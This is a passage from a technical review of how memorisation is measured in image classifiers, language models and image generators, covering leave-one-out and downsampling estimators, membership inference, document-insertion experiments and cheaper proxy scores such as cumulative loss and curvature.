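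Like the memorisation score, the C-score doesn't separate wrong labels from rare but useful examples. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, deleting the lowest-scoring pictures raised test accuracy at first, then lowered it after about 10,000 deletions. Jiang and colleagues explain that the mislabelled pictures mostly came first in the deletion order, followed by rare but correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, which has fewer wrong labels, deleting the lowest-scoring pictures was no better than deleting random ones.

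### The privacy onion effect

If two pictures can replace each other, deleting one makes the other a singleton. The remaining picture's LOO memorisation rises from 0 to 1, and its downsampled memorisation rises from 0.3 to 1. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in *The Privacy Onion Effect* when they tried to protect privacy by deleting the most exposed training pictures.

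Carlini and colleagues measured exposure by averaging the success of membership inference over 200,000 small networks. In this attack, an attacker guesses whether a target model was trained on a given picture. The attacker trains other models on random halves of the data, then checks whether the target model's confidence on the picture is closer to that of the models trained on it or the models trained without it. The downsampling estimator has a similar design but uses right and wrong answers instead of confidence.

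On CIFAR-10, the attack identified 1.5% of the training pictures when it was set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures that were not in the training data. Among the 45,000 least exposed training pictures, it identified only 0.1%. After the other 5,000 were deleted and the model was retrained, it identified 0.6% of the remaining pictures, because some that had been safe were now exposed. Had their exposure not changed, the deletion would have made the attack 15 times less successful. Carlini and colleagues compare this effect to peeling an onion, where removing one layer uncovers the next. Deleting 5,000 random pictures, or the 5,000 safest ones, left the attack about as successful as before.

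A few similar pictures accounted for much of the protection. For the five pictures whose exposure rose most when Carlini and colleagues removed duplicates from the dataset, deleting one or two duplicates of each raised the attack's advantage over guessing by an average of 42 percentage points. For ten pictures without duplicates, deleting all 5,000 exposed pictures raised the advantage from 42 to 80 points, and deleting 25 chosen ones gave more than half of that rise. Filling the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 did not restore the protection, which suggests that the exposure did not rise because the deletions freed up room in the network to memorise other pictures.

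These experiments measure exposure to an attack, not memorisation in Feldman's sense. The attack can succeed on a picture that networks label correctly whether or not they trained on it, because training on it still raises their confidence. But the results suggest that a picture's score depends on which similar pictures are in the data. A picture with an LOO memorisation of zero may therefore become vulnerable when someone else's data is deleted. The downsampled value partly reflects this risk, at least for pairs, because it averages over training sets that include some without the other picture.

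### What a direct comparison would take

*Datamodels* reports the closest existing test, a deletion experiment. For each of a few hundred CIFAR-10 test pictures, the researchers deleted sets of 10 to 1,280 training pictures from the full dataset and retrained 20 times per set. They compared the resulting changes in margin with those predicted by datamodels fitted to half-size subsets. Across all the test pictures and deleted sets, the predicted and actual changes had a Pearson correlation of 0.96, so weights measured at half the size of the dataset carried over well to the full dataset.

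This is encouraging for downsampling, but it doesn't show whether the two values match for single pictures. The smallest sets contained ten pictures, and including much larger sets makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation would also be the same if every weight were too large by the same factor.

None of these studies compared individual downsampled values with LOO retraining using enough seeds to average out the noise. The LOO values in *Data Banzhaf* were too unstable for such a comparison, and the 2,550-run test on GPT-2 small evaluated only gradient-based methods.

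The comparison now takes little enough compute to be practical. One could choose 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, including ordinary ones, apparent singletons and known near-duplicates, and train 100 networks without each of them and 100 on the full dataset. These 5,100 runs would estimate each picture's memorisation with a standard deviation of about 0.05 or less. The fast network in *Datamodels* takes 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10, so at about twice that time per run, the test would take two days on one graphics processor. *Datamodels* also released the predictions of four million such networks, including 600,000 trained on 75% subsets, so the downsampled values would need no new training. If near-duplicate pairs behave like the interchangeable photographs, each picture in a pair should score about 0.25 in the 75% subsets and close to zero when only one of the pair is deleted from the full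 dataset.

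## Has this been done for language models and image generators?

Researchers have applied the downsampling estimator to language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and to simple image generators. For larger models, they insert chosen documents into a training run or study the order in which one model saw its data. These methods need much less compute, but they measure average effects over many documents instead of giving each document a score.

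### Scoring a text without a label

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Each training example here is a whole document, which involves hundreds of predictions and has no class label. Usynin and colleagues point out that Feldman's definition still works with any performance measure that doesn't require a label.

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* uses the downsampling estimator with per-token accuracy, the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction matches the text. Suppose models whose training data includes a 200-token news report predict 120 of its tokens correctly on average, and models trained without it predict 64. The report's counterfactual memorisation is then 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28.

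Other studies use the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct tokens. Like the loss of an image classifier, it reflects changes in the model's confidence even when its top guess stays the same.

### Rare text and repeated text

The researchers used news articles from RealNews, web pages from C4 and English Wikipedia articles from Wiki40B. For each collection, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each with 60 passes over a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points higher on the training text than on new text in all three collections, so average memorisation was about 0.16 to 0.17.

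The highest-scoring texts were unconventional, such as tables, lists, passages in several languages and a report in capital letters that scored 0.65. News reports of specific events usually scored in the middle of the range or somewhat above it. Two stock market posts written from the same template scored only 0.036. The hardest texts, many of them garbled, also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

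Templates score low for the same reason as interchangeable photographs. If each model trains on a random quarter of the data, and any one of $k$ copies is enough to learn the text, each copy gets $0.75^{k-1}$ of the score it would have alone. That is 75% for two copies, 32% for five and 0.4% for twenty, so the estimator filters out text that is repeated many times but not text that occurs twice. About 38,000 of the RealNews articles had a near-duplicate, and among these the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and memorisation was −0.39.

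Repeating a text with small changes lowers its self-influence but makes a model reproduce it more easily. Meeus and colleagues tested this by further training GPT-Neo models on random halves of 1,500 short texts. Most texts were unique, but for 100 questions they included five versions of the answer, four of them with one token replaced at random. Self-influence averaged 0.50 for these repeated texts and 1.41 for the unique ones. When given only the question, the models produced answers that overlapped with the original about five times as much for the repeated texts as for the unique ones.

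If the five versions had been fully interchangeable, each would have kept only $0.5^4$, or 6%, of the self-influence of a unique text. They kept 35%, so adding another version still improved the prediction when others were present. Near-duplicates in real text probably behave the same way, so the formula for exact substitutes would give a lower limit on their self-influence.

A model can reproduce text that doesn't appear verbatim in its training data. In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), a language model completed 74.4% of such sequences word for word. Extraction alone therefore doesn't prove that a particular document was responsible.

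### Influence on other articles

The same 400 models also show which training articles improve performance on articles outside the training set. Most new articles were barely affected by any single training article. The table gives examples of pairs from RealNews in which the training article had more influence on the new one.

| Influence | Relation between the training article and the new one |
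|---|---|
| 0.378 | The same page at two versions of its web address |
| 0.121 | Almost the same agency report on two news sites |
| 0.067 | Reports of one ice hockey game with slightly different wording |
| 0.036 | Different reports on the same food recall |

The researchers saw no relation between the articles in pairs with influence below 0.02. The strongest pairs are copies, as they were in the image datasets, so they are weak evidence that memorisation helps with truly new data. The two reports on the food recall are a better example of what Feldman's theory describes, but the influence between them is small. Articles with memorisation above 0.4 tended to have less influence on new articles. The researchers suggest that many of them are low-quality text that doesn't help predict other articles.

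They also measured influence on 24,576 articles written by Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on RealNews. They compared how well their small models predicted each generated article with and without a given training article. The largest influences were about half as large as those on real articles. The researchers suggest this may be because the sample of generated articles was small and because Grover had trained on many articles outside their 2.1 million.

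However, Grover wrote the generated articles, not the small models. A high score shows that a generated article shares rare details with a training article, but it doesn't show what Grover would have written without that training article. Measuring this would require retraining Grover without it.

### Text classifiers

Text classification needs less adaptation because each text has a label. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* scored memorisation with influence functions instead of random subsets, using classifiers built on the small language model DistilBERT. In one task, classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, deleting the 30% of training sentences with the highest scores lowered test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The difference is only about 13 of the 1,821 test sentences, but deleting the highest-scoring examples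 also lowered accuracy more than random deletion in two other text tasks.

Because annotators had labelled the phrases within each sentence, the researchers could check whether memorised examples were atypical without relying only on their own judgement. In the most memorised tenth of the negative sentences, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in all negative sentences and 15% in the least memorised tenth. A typical sentence in the most memorised group praises a film's premise before condemning the rest.

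The influence scores are less certain than the deletion results. They come from one trained model with most of its layers frozen, and influence function estimates can differ greatly from the results of retraining. The deletion test retrained the classifiers five times for each setting, so it is good evidence that the high-scoring sentences were useful as a group.

### Image generators

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, extended the definition to density models. These assign a probability density to every possible picture, and can generate new pictures by sampling from it. The memorisation score is the change in the logarithm of a picture's density:

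$$M_i = \log P_D(x_i) - \log P_{D \setminus x_i}(x_i)$$

Each $P$ is an average over training runs. A score of 10 means that including the picture makes its density about 22,000 times as high.

To estimate the score, van den Burg and Williams split the data into ten equal parts and trained ten models, each without one part. They did this for ten random splits, so each picture was in the training data of 90 of the 100 models and missing from the other ten. This is downsampling with 90% subsets, except that every picture is used to train the same number of models.

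Averaging densities before taking the logarithm can inflate the scores. When log densities vary widely between models, the highest density largely determines each average, and the group of 90 models is more likely to include a very high one than the group of ten. If the log density had a standard deviation of 10 across models, even a picture that no model had memorised would score about 7. Averaging the logarithms instead would avoid this.

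The experiments used variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the most memorised pictures looked odd, but others looked ordinary. On CelebA, a set of 162,770 photographs of faces, more than half of the most memorised 5% had log densities within the central 90% of values for all the pictures, so the models treated many of them as normal.

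Another experiment found strong memorisation without a generalisation gap. With a low learning rate (the size of each parameter update), the training and test losses on MNIST were about the same, yet one image had a score of about 80. Its log density was −178 when the model was trained without it and −97 when the model was trained with it, which is about average for images of that digit.

Van den Burg and Williams also compared their scores with a common test for copying, which checks whether generated pictures are unusually close to training pictures. They found no strong correlation. The two methods measure different things, and the test measured closeness by crudely comparing pixels. The memorisation score can in principle be used on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, but they didn't include any in their experiments.

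### Using the order of the data

All these estimates average over many models. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) instead estimated how much one particular model memorised, using copies of it saved during training. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers published the saved copies and the exact order of the training data.

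Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. It compares how much the model improved on a batch of text after training on it with how much it improved on held-out text over the same period:

$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

$\bar{Y}_c(g)$ is the average log-likelihood, at step $c$, of the texts that the model trained on at step $g$, with $g = \infty$ for texts it never trained on. If the log-likelihood rises by 30 for the batch and by 20 for the held-out text between the two saved copies, the estimated memorisation is 10.

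This comparison assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it as much as on the held-out text. It also assumes that the batch has no effect on the model before the model trains on it. Parallel trends doesn't require the two sets of text to be equally easy, and a random data order makes it plausible. But it could fail if, for example, the held-out text contained more templates and the model kept getting better at those by training on other documents.

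Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. Much of what the models memorised at first had faded by the end of the first pass through the data, and memorisation was strongest for the last batches.

The method needs no new training and is useful for studying when and how much a model memorises, but it doesn't give reliable scores for individual documents. Lesci and colleagues grouped the data into blocks of 1,000 batches and sampled about 100 texts from each. If one text gained 50 in log-likelihood from memorisation and the other 99 gained nothing, the estimate for the block would be only 0.5.

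### Thousands of reference models

The closest match to Feldman and Zhang's design at a larger scale comes from privacy research. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to about 1 billion parameters. Most experiments used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a set of C4 documents. For the largest models, each half contained about 51 million documents, or 20.4 billion tokens.

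About 64 of the 128 models were trained on any given document, and the rest were not. Hayes and colleagues used the losses of these two groups for membership inference, the attack that Carlini and colleagues ran on image networks. The difference between the groups' average losses would also give a downsampling estimate of memorisation for each of about 100 million documents.

These estimates would be noisy. If the loss on a document has standard deviation $s$ in both groups, the difference has a standard error of

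$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{64}} \approx 0.18\,s$$

The attack's success roughly indicates how large the signal is. For the largest models, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.553. The AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random training document above a random document left out, so guessing would give 0.5. If the losses followed two equally wide bell curves, an AUC of 0.553 would correspond to a shift of about $0.19\,s$, only slightly more than the standard error. For models with 85 million parameters, the AUC was 0.699, which would correspond to a shift of about $0.74\,s$. At the largest size, 128 models are therefore enough to find documents with unusually large effects, but not to rank ordinary ones.

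The number of passes through the data matters a great deal. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models on about 524,000 documents, the same number as each model in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* saw. The AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.944 after three and almost 1 after 13. Memorisation scores after 60 passes are therefore probably much higher than they would be for a model that reads each document once, as large language models often do.

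A document that can be detected as training data cannot necessarily be extracted from the model. Of the 1,000 documents that the attack most confidently flagged for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 had been in its training data. Extracting even the easiest of these with a 90% chance of success would take more than 230,000 attempts.

### Inserting chosen documents

Researchers can still measure average memorisation with only one or two training runs if they randomise which documents go into the training data. In the comparison with a randomised trial, each patient is then a document rather than a training run.

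In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of language models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In each pair, the standard model trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text with added book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions. They randomly assigned each added text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although some smaller sets of texts used fewer levels. The main set has eight models, four with 1 billion parameters and four with 8 billion.

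At the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all tasks than those trained on 100 billion. In separate 1-billion-parameter runs, the final model showed no sign of memorising texts inserted only in the first quarter of training, and it showed more memorisation of texts inserted only in the last quarter than of texts spread over the whole run. This agrees with what Lesci and colleagues found using a very different method.

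For some tests, models trained on 100 billion tokens answered a question more accurately when their training data included just one copy of it. But memorising questions gave little or no benefit on other questions from the same test, and on one test accuracy on the other questions fell. This doesn't contradict Feldman's theory, because questions in the same test need not belong to the same subpopulation.

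Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments in one training run. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens and changed 1.8% of the data. For comparison, they used OLMo-2-1B, an existing model with nearly the same training but without the changes. Including four copies of a test question in the training data raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point over unseen questions, and including 144 copies raised it by 19 points. The run also reproduced the main results of five earlier studies.

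Sharing a training run saves computation only if the experiments don't affect each other's results. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested for such interactions by training existing models further on the data for different experiments, and found them negligible. Wei and colleagues trained three models, each with only one kind of inserted text, and the results matched those of the model trained with all the kinds. These checks support the average results, but they could miss an interaction between two particular documents.

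Insertion can show that one copy of a certain kind of text has an effect on average, but it can't reliably measure the effect of one particular text, because that comparison has only one run with the text and one without it.

### How far are these from the largest models?

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The table uses this rule to compare the studies with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. The first row's token count assumes 400 tokens per document, the average that Hayes and colleagues give for C4.

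| Models | Parameters | Runs of this kind | Tokens per run | Operations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, C4 | 112 million | 400 | 13 billion | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| Hayes and colleagues, largest size | 1.02 billion | 128 | 20.4 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, main model | 1.5 billion | 1 | 210 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Wei and colleagues, largest pair | 8 billion | 2 | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² |
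| Llama 3, largest version | 405 billion | 1 | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |

One Llama 3 run took about 1,500 times as much computation as the largest insertion run and about 290,000 times as much as training one of the largest reference models. Training all 128 of those reference models took less computation than one run of the largest *Hubble* model.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. Lesci and colleagues found that memorisation patterns in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model could be predicted from those in the 410-million-parameter model. But all the Pythia models trained on the same data, whereas developers usually train larger models on more. When Hayes and colleagues increased the data in proportion to model size, the attack's AUC fell from 0.689 at 302 million parameters to 0.547 at 489 million, then rose to 0.654 at 604 million. With the amount of data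 fixed, the attack steadily improved as the models grew. A forecast for a much larger model therefore has to account for the amount of training data as well as model size, and these uneven results provide little basis for a precise forecast.

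## Can memorisation be scored without training thousands of models?

Feldman and Zhang tried to speed up their estimator by retraining only the last layer of a network, but this missed nearly all the memorised pictures. Later researchers had more success with scores from a single training run. The best of these scores rank pictures in roughly the same order as the downsampling estimator, but they don't show which test pictures a training picture helps.

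### Retraining only the last layer

An image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns the features into a label. Feldman and Zhang trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and kept its features fixed. They trained 4,000 new last layers, each on a random 70% of the pictures. Each took about 20 seconds, 720 times faster than training a whole network. The approach was reasonable because the last layer alone has more than 200,000 parameters, enough in principle to memorise many labels.

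When only the last layer was retrained on fixed features, 38 pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when whole networks were retrained. The scores were lower because the fixed features came from a network that had already trained on every picture. In fitting a picture of a half-hidden bee, for example, that network had learned to give it features like those of other bees. A new last layer could then label the picture correctly without training on it, so the picture's score was close to zero.

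Test accuracy is further evidence of the same leak. The new last layers reached 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.9% of the network that supplied the features, while whole networks trained on 70% of the data reached only 72.3%. The influence estimates were also poor. In most of the 457 pairs that the last layers gave an influence above 0.15, the two pictures did not look alike. A score that takes less compute therefore has to reflect how the features form during training.

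### Scores from the course of training

Feldman and Zhang published their scores for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet so that others could look for substitutes that need less computation. Most depend on how quickly a network learns each picture. An update that improves the prediction for one ordinary bee also improves it for other ordinary bees, so the network soon labels them all correctly. Few other pictures help with the half-hidden bee, so the network learns it mainly from the one update per epoch that includes it. Early in training, the prediction for a picture is therefore a rough guide to what a network trained without that picture would predict.

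*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) scores each example by the first training step after which the network always labels it correctly. In *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*, Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) used the probability that a network assigned to the correct label, averaged over all epochs. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, this average had a rank correlation of −0.91 with memorisation. The correlation is negative because networks assign high probability to the correct label early in training for pictures that don't have to be memorised. For a smaller network on CIFAR-10, it was −0.80. Recording the probabilities on CIFAR-100 took eight and a half minutes, 8% of the time for one training run. By their figures, computing the full memorisation scores takes about 240 days.

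Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up the loss on each example over the whole of training:

$$\text{CSL}(z_i) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathcal{L}(z_i;\, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the parameters at step $t$, and CSL stands for cumulative sample loss. Suppose the loss on a picture of an ordinary bee is 2.0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in four successive epochs, and the loss on a picture of a half-hidden bee is 4.0, 0.6, 3.0 and 0.2. The sums are 2.5 and 7.8. The network classifies both pictures correctly in the second epoch, but then forgets the half-hidden bee and relearns it. A score based on the first correct answer would rank the two pictures as equally easy.

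When Ravikumar and colleagues gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures wrong labels, CSL ranked a mislabelled picture above a correctly labelled one about 98% of the time. Ranking pictures by the epoch of the first correct answer did no better than chance. CSL uses losses that training already calculates, so it adds no computation to a training run. It needs about 10,000 times less computation than the downsampling estimator.

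In *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues from the same group propose a newer score. It adds up the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how much small changes to a picture would change its loss. They stop training when the overall size of the network's weights peaks. This makes the score about 10 times faster to compute than CSL and up to 100,000 times faster than the downsampling estimator.

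### Curvature around an example

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as a picture's pixels change. The network predicts "bee" for inputs near a typical picture of a bee, so the loss stays low and flat there. To fit a bee that looks like a mushroom, the network may have to label a small region "bee" inside a larger region labelled "mushroom". The loss is then low at that picture but rises steeply around it.

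Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured this with

$$\text{Curv}(x) = \mathbb{E}_v\big[\lVert H_x v \rVert^2\big]$$

where $H_x$ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $v$ is a random list of +1s and −1s. They approximated $H_x v$ by comparing the gradient at the picture with the gradient a small step away, so they never had to compute $H_x$. They averaged the results over the epochs of a single training run.

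When Garg and colleagues trained without weight decay, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 pictures with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels, such as "girl" and "baby". These labelling errors do not stand out in the published memorisation scores. Garg and colleagues suggest that the networks behind those scores did not train long enough to memorise these pairs fully.

The definition of memorisation suggests another reason. A network can't predict two different labels for identical pictures, so when it trains on both copies it matches each label about half the time. When it trains without the "girl" copy, it predicts "baby", and vice versa. Each copy's leave-one-out (LOO) memorisation is therefore about 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which is high but far from the top of the list. The score can approach 1 only if the copies differ slightly and the network learns to tell them apart.

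There is also a theorem about curvature, but it gives little support for using it as a score. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, prove an upper bound of the form

$$\text{mem}(z_i) \;\le\; \frac{\text{expected curvature at } z_i}{L} + c$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $c$ is the same for every example. One part of $c$ is about $4n\gamma/L$, where $\gamma$ limits the gap between the average loss on training data and on new data. With 50,000 examples and a gap of a tenth of $L$, this part alone is 20,000, while memorisation can never exceed 1. The curvature in the theorem is also that of networks trained without the example, whereas the practical score comes from a network trained with it. The case for curvature therefore rests on measured correlations.

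### Geometry of the finished network

All these scores average or add up measurements made during training. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, need only the finished network. They treat each picture as a point whose coordinates are the network's raw scores for the classes. The magnitude potential of a point $z$ measures how well a set of points $X$ represents it:

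$$\rho(z, X) = \sum_{x \in X} w(x)\, e^{-t\, d(z, x)}$$

Here $d$ is distance and $t$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The weights $w$ make the potential exactly 1 at every point in $X$. If $X$ consists of two points with similarity $s$, each has a weight of $1/(1+s)$. Two distant points therefore each have a weight of nearly 1, while two that almost coincide each have about 0.5 and so count as one, which keeps dense clusters from outweighing isolated points merely because they contain more points.

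A picture's score is its potential with respect to its own class divided by its potential with respect to all the data, leaving out the picture itself. A bee surrounded by other bees has a high ratio. If a bee is surrounded by mushrooms, its potential might be 0.2 for bees and 0.8 for all the data, a ratio of 0.25. On CIFAR-100, the ratio had a rank correlation of −0.763 with the published memorisation scores. The last-layer test showed that a new last layer can't detect most memorisation from a finished network's features, but this correlation shows that some trace of it remains in the network's outputs.

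### How good is the match?

The table compares several scores with memorisation. The rank correlations come from Zhao and Triantafillou and from Torkamani and colleagues, and the Pearson correlations come from the 2025 paper by Ravikumar and colleagues.

| Score | Rank correlation, CIFAR-100 | Pearson correlation, CIFAR-100 | Pearson correlation, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence during training | −0.91 | – | – |
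| Cumulative sample loss | – | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Magnitude potential ratio | −0.76 | – | – |
| Curvature | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Loss at the end of training | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The two scores that track learning directly are the most accurate. The final loss predicts memorisation poorly on CIFAR-100, probably because the network fits almost everything by the end of training. Curvature is less accurate and slower to compute. In Zhao and Triantafillou's CIFAR-100 test, it took 2.4 times as long as a full training run, but less than a thousandth of the time needed for the full memorisation scores.

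Some papers report higher figures because they use cosine similarity, which doesn't subtract the averages first. Garg and colleagues report 0.82 for curvature on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet, and CSL reaches 0.87 and 0.79. These numbers are less impressive than they look because memorisation averages about 0.28 on CIFAR-100, so a useless score that gave every picture the same value would have a cosine similarity of at least 0.53.

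The problem is worse among the most memorised pictures, which matter most for the long-tail theory. For the top 5,000 on CIFAR-100, CSL has a cosine similarity of 0.93 but a Pearson correlation of 0.40. For the top 50,000 on ImageNet, the figures are 0.94 and 0.21. If all memorisation scores in such a group lie between 0.9 and 1, giving every picture the same score would produce a cosine similarity above 0.99. Some drop in Pearson correlation is normal when pictures have similar scores, but 0.21 means CSL accounts for only about 4% of the variance within the group.

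Torkamani and colleagues also checked how many of the 500 most memorised CIFAR-100 pictures were in each score's top 500. There were 88 for the magnitude potential ratio, far more than the five expected by chance. There were only 18 for the network's margin between the correct class and the best wrong one, despite a rank correlation of −0.655. This test is harsh because many pictures may have memorisation scores close to 1, and their exact order is partly noise. The overlap between two of Feldman and Zhang's runs dropped near a score of 1, although the scores barely differed.

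A rough ranking of examples by memorisation is enough for some purposes. Zhao and Triantafillou applied low-compute scores to machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They split 3,000 examples into three groups by score and used existing algorithms to unlearn one group at a time, starting with the least memorised. Some low-compute scores worked better than the full memorisation scores.

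### Curvature in diffusion models

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether curvature can detect when an image generator starts to copy its training data. They trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 4,096 small ImageNet pictures, and sets of 128 and 10,240 faces. They then counted how many generated pictures were much closer to one training picture than to any other.

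For the faces, the average curvature was at first about the same on training and held-out pictures, but the two averages separated when copying began to accelerate. On ImageNet, the loss on held-out pictures kept falling as copying increased, so it did not reveal the copying. Curvature can be measured without generating any pictures, which makes it a promising signal for when to stop training.

Curvature was much less useful for individual pictures. When the models began copying training pictures, the ones they copied had higher curvature than the others. Later the models copied every training picture, some far more often than others, and a picture's curvature did not predict how often it was copied.

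Sule and colleagues propose a counterfactual score for single pictures, the average change in log density when the picture is added to the training data. It resembles van den Burg and Williams's score but averages log densities instead of densities. Sule and colleagues also prove a bound on the corresponding change in loss, which depends on the picture's curvature in a model trained without it. Computing that bound for every picture would still require retraining.

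### Does the score measure storage?

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* raises the more basic objection that the downsampling estimator measures whether the rest of the data predicts a picture's label, not whether the network stores the picture. In its example, two pictures are interchangeable, and neither gets a high score even if the network stores both.

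The paper's alternative gives each training picture a second, random label. An extra output layer learns to predict these labels from the network's features, without changing those features, while the rest of the network learns the normal task. A random label has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the extra layer can predict it only if the features more or less identify that particular picture. The score is how often the prediction is right over 50 training runs.

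On CIFAR-100, the downsampling scores and the random-label scores have a correlation of only 0.08. Their distributions also differ, with two peaks for the downsampling scores and roughly a single bell curve for the random-label scores. Noise in the random-label scores can't explain the low correlation. Separate estimates of those scores have a correlation of about 0.9 with each other, so noise in them would lower the correlation between the two measures by only about 5%.

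The objection is right about the downsampling score, since networks fit nearly all their training pictures. But Feldman's definition concerns the memorisation of labels, so it is meant to capture whether the rest of the data predicts the label. A network may store many details from a picture of an ordinary bee without needing that picture to label the bee correctly. The long-tail theory is about pictures the network does need, so the downsampling score is the right one for testing it. The random-label score may be more relevant to privacy, where stored details can matter even if they don't affect the label.

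The random-label score may also measure more than storage, because a trained network could produce distinctive features for a picture it has never seen. The extra layer failed to learn the random labels from an untrained network's features, so the distinctive features do develop during training. Showing that they come from training on those particular pictures would require comparing them with the features of pictures left out of training.

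The two approaches do agree about where memorisation happens. In a network trained on ImageNet, an extra layer attached after the first block predicted almost none of the random labels, while layers attached after later blocks predicted many. This fits the last-layer test, in which the features already encoded most of the memorised labels.

In the random-label experiments, a penalty that suppressed memorisation lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the drop was smaller on the version from which Barz and Denzler had removed near-duplicates. Part of the benefit of memorisation on the original test set therefore comes from repeated photographs.

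### What a ranking leaves out

Even a score that took little compute and matched every memorisation score exactly would give only one number per training picture. Readers couldn't use it to identify the 964 memorised CIFAR-100 pictures that belonged to a strong pair, or the test pictures they helped. As with the memorisation scores, they also couldn't use it to separate useful rare pictures from mislabelled ones.

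A picture can also be hard to learn for reasons largely unrelated to its subject. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, studied Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. Networks learn the backgrounds first, so a common land bird photographed over water can get a higher difficulty score than an unusual bird against the expected background. The high score may still reflect memorisation accurately, since a network trained without that picture might also rely on the background and get the bird wrong, but it doesn't mean that the bird itself is rare.

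*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed that people who supply training data can deliberately inflate both memorisation scores and the substitutes that take less computation.

One could use a score that takes little compute to pick a few hundred promising pictures, then measure their influence by retraining. This could make the estimates more accurate, but it wouldn't reduce the number of models, because training on random subsets already gives estimates for every picture at once. Suppose 500 pictures make the shortlist, and each model trains on a random half of them plus all 49,500 others. Each training set would then contain about 99.5% of the data, so the results should usually be much closer to true LOO values than those from 70% subsets. The main exception would be near-duplicates that both made the shortlist, since half of the models trained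 without one of them would also lack the other.
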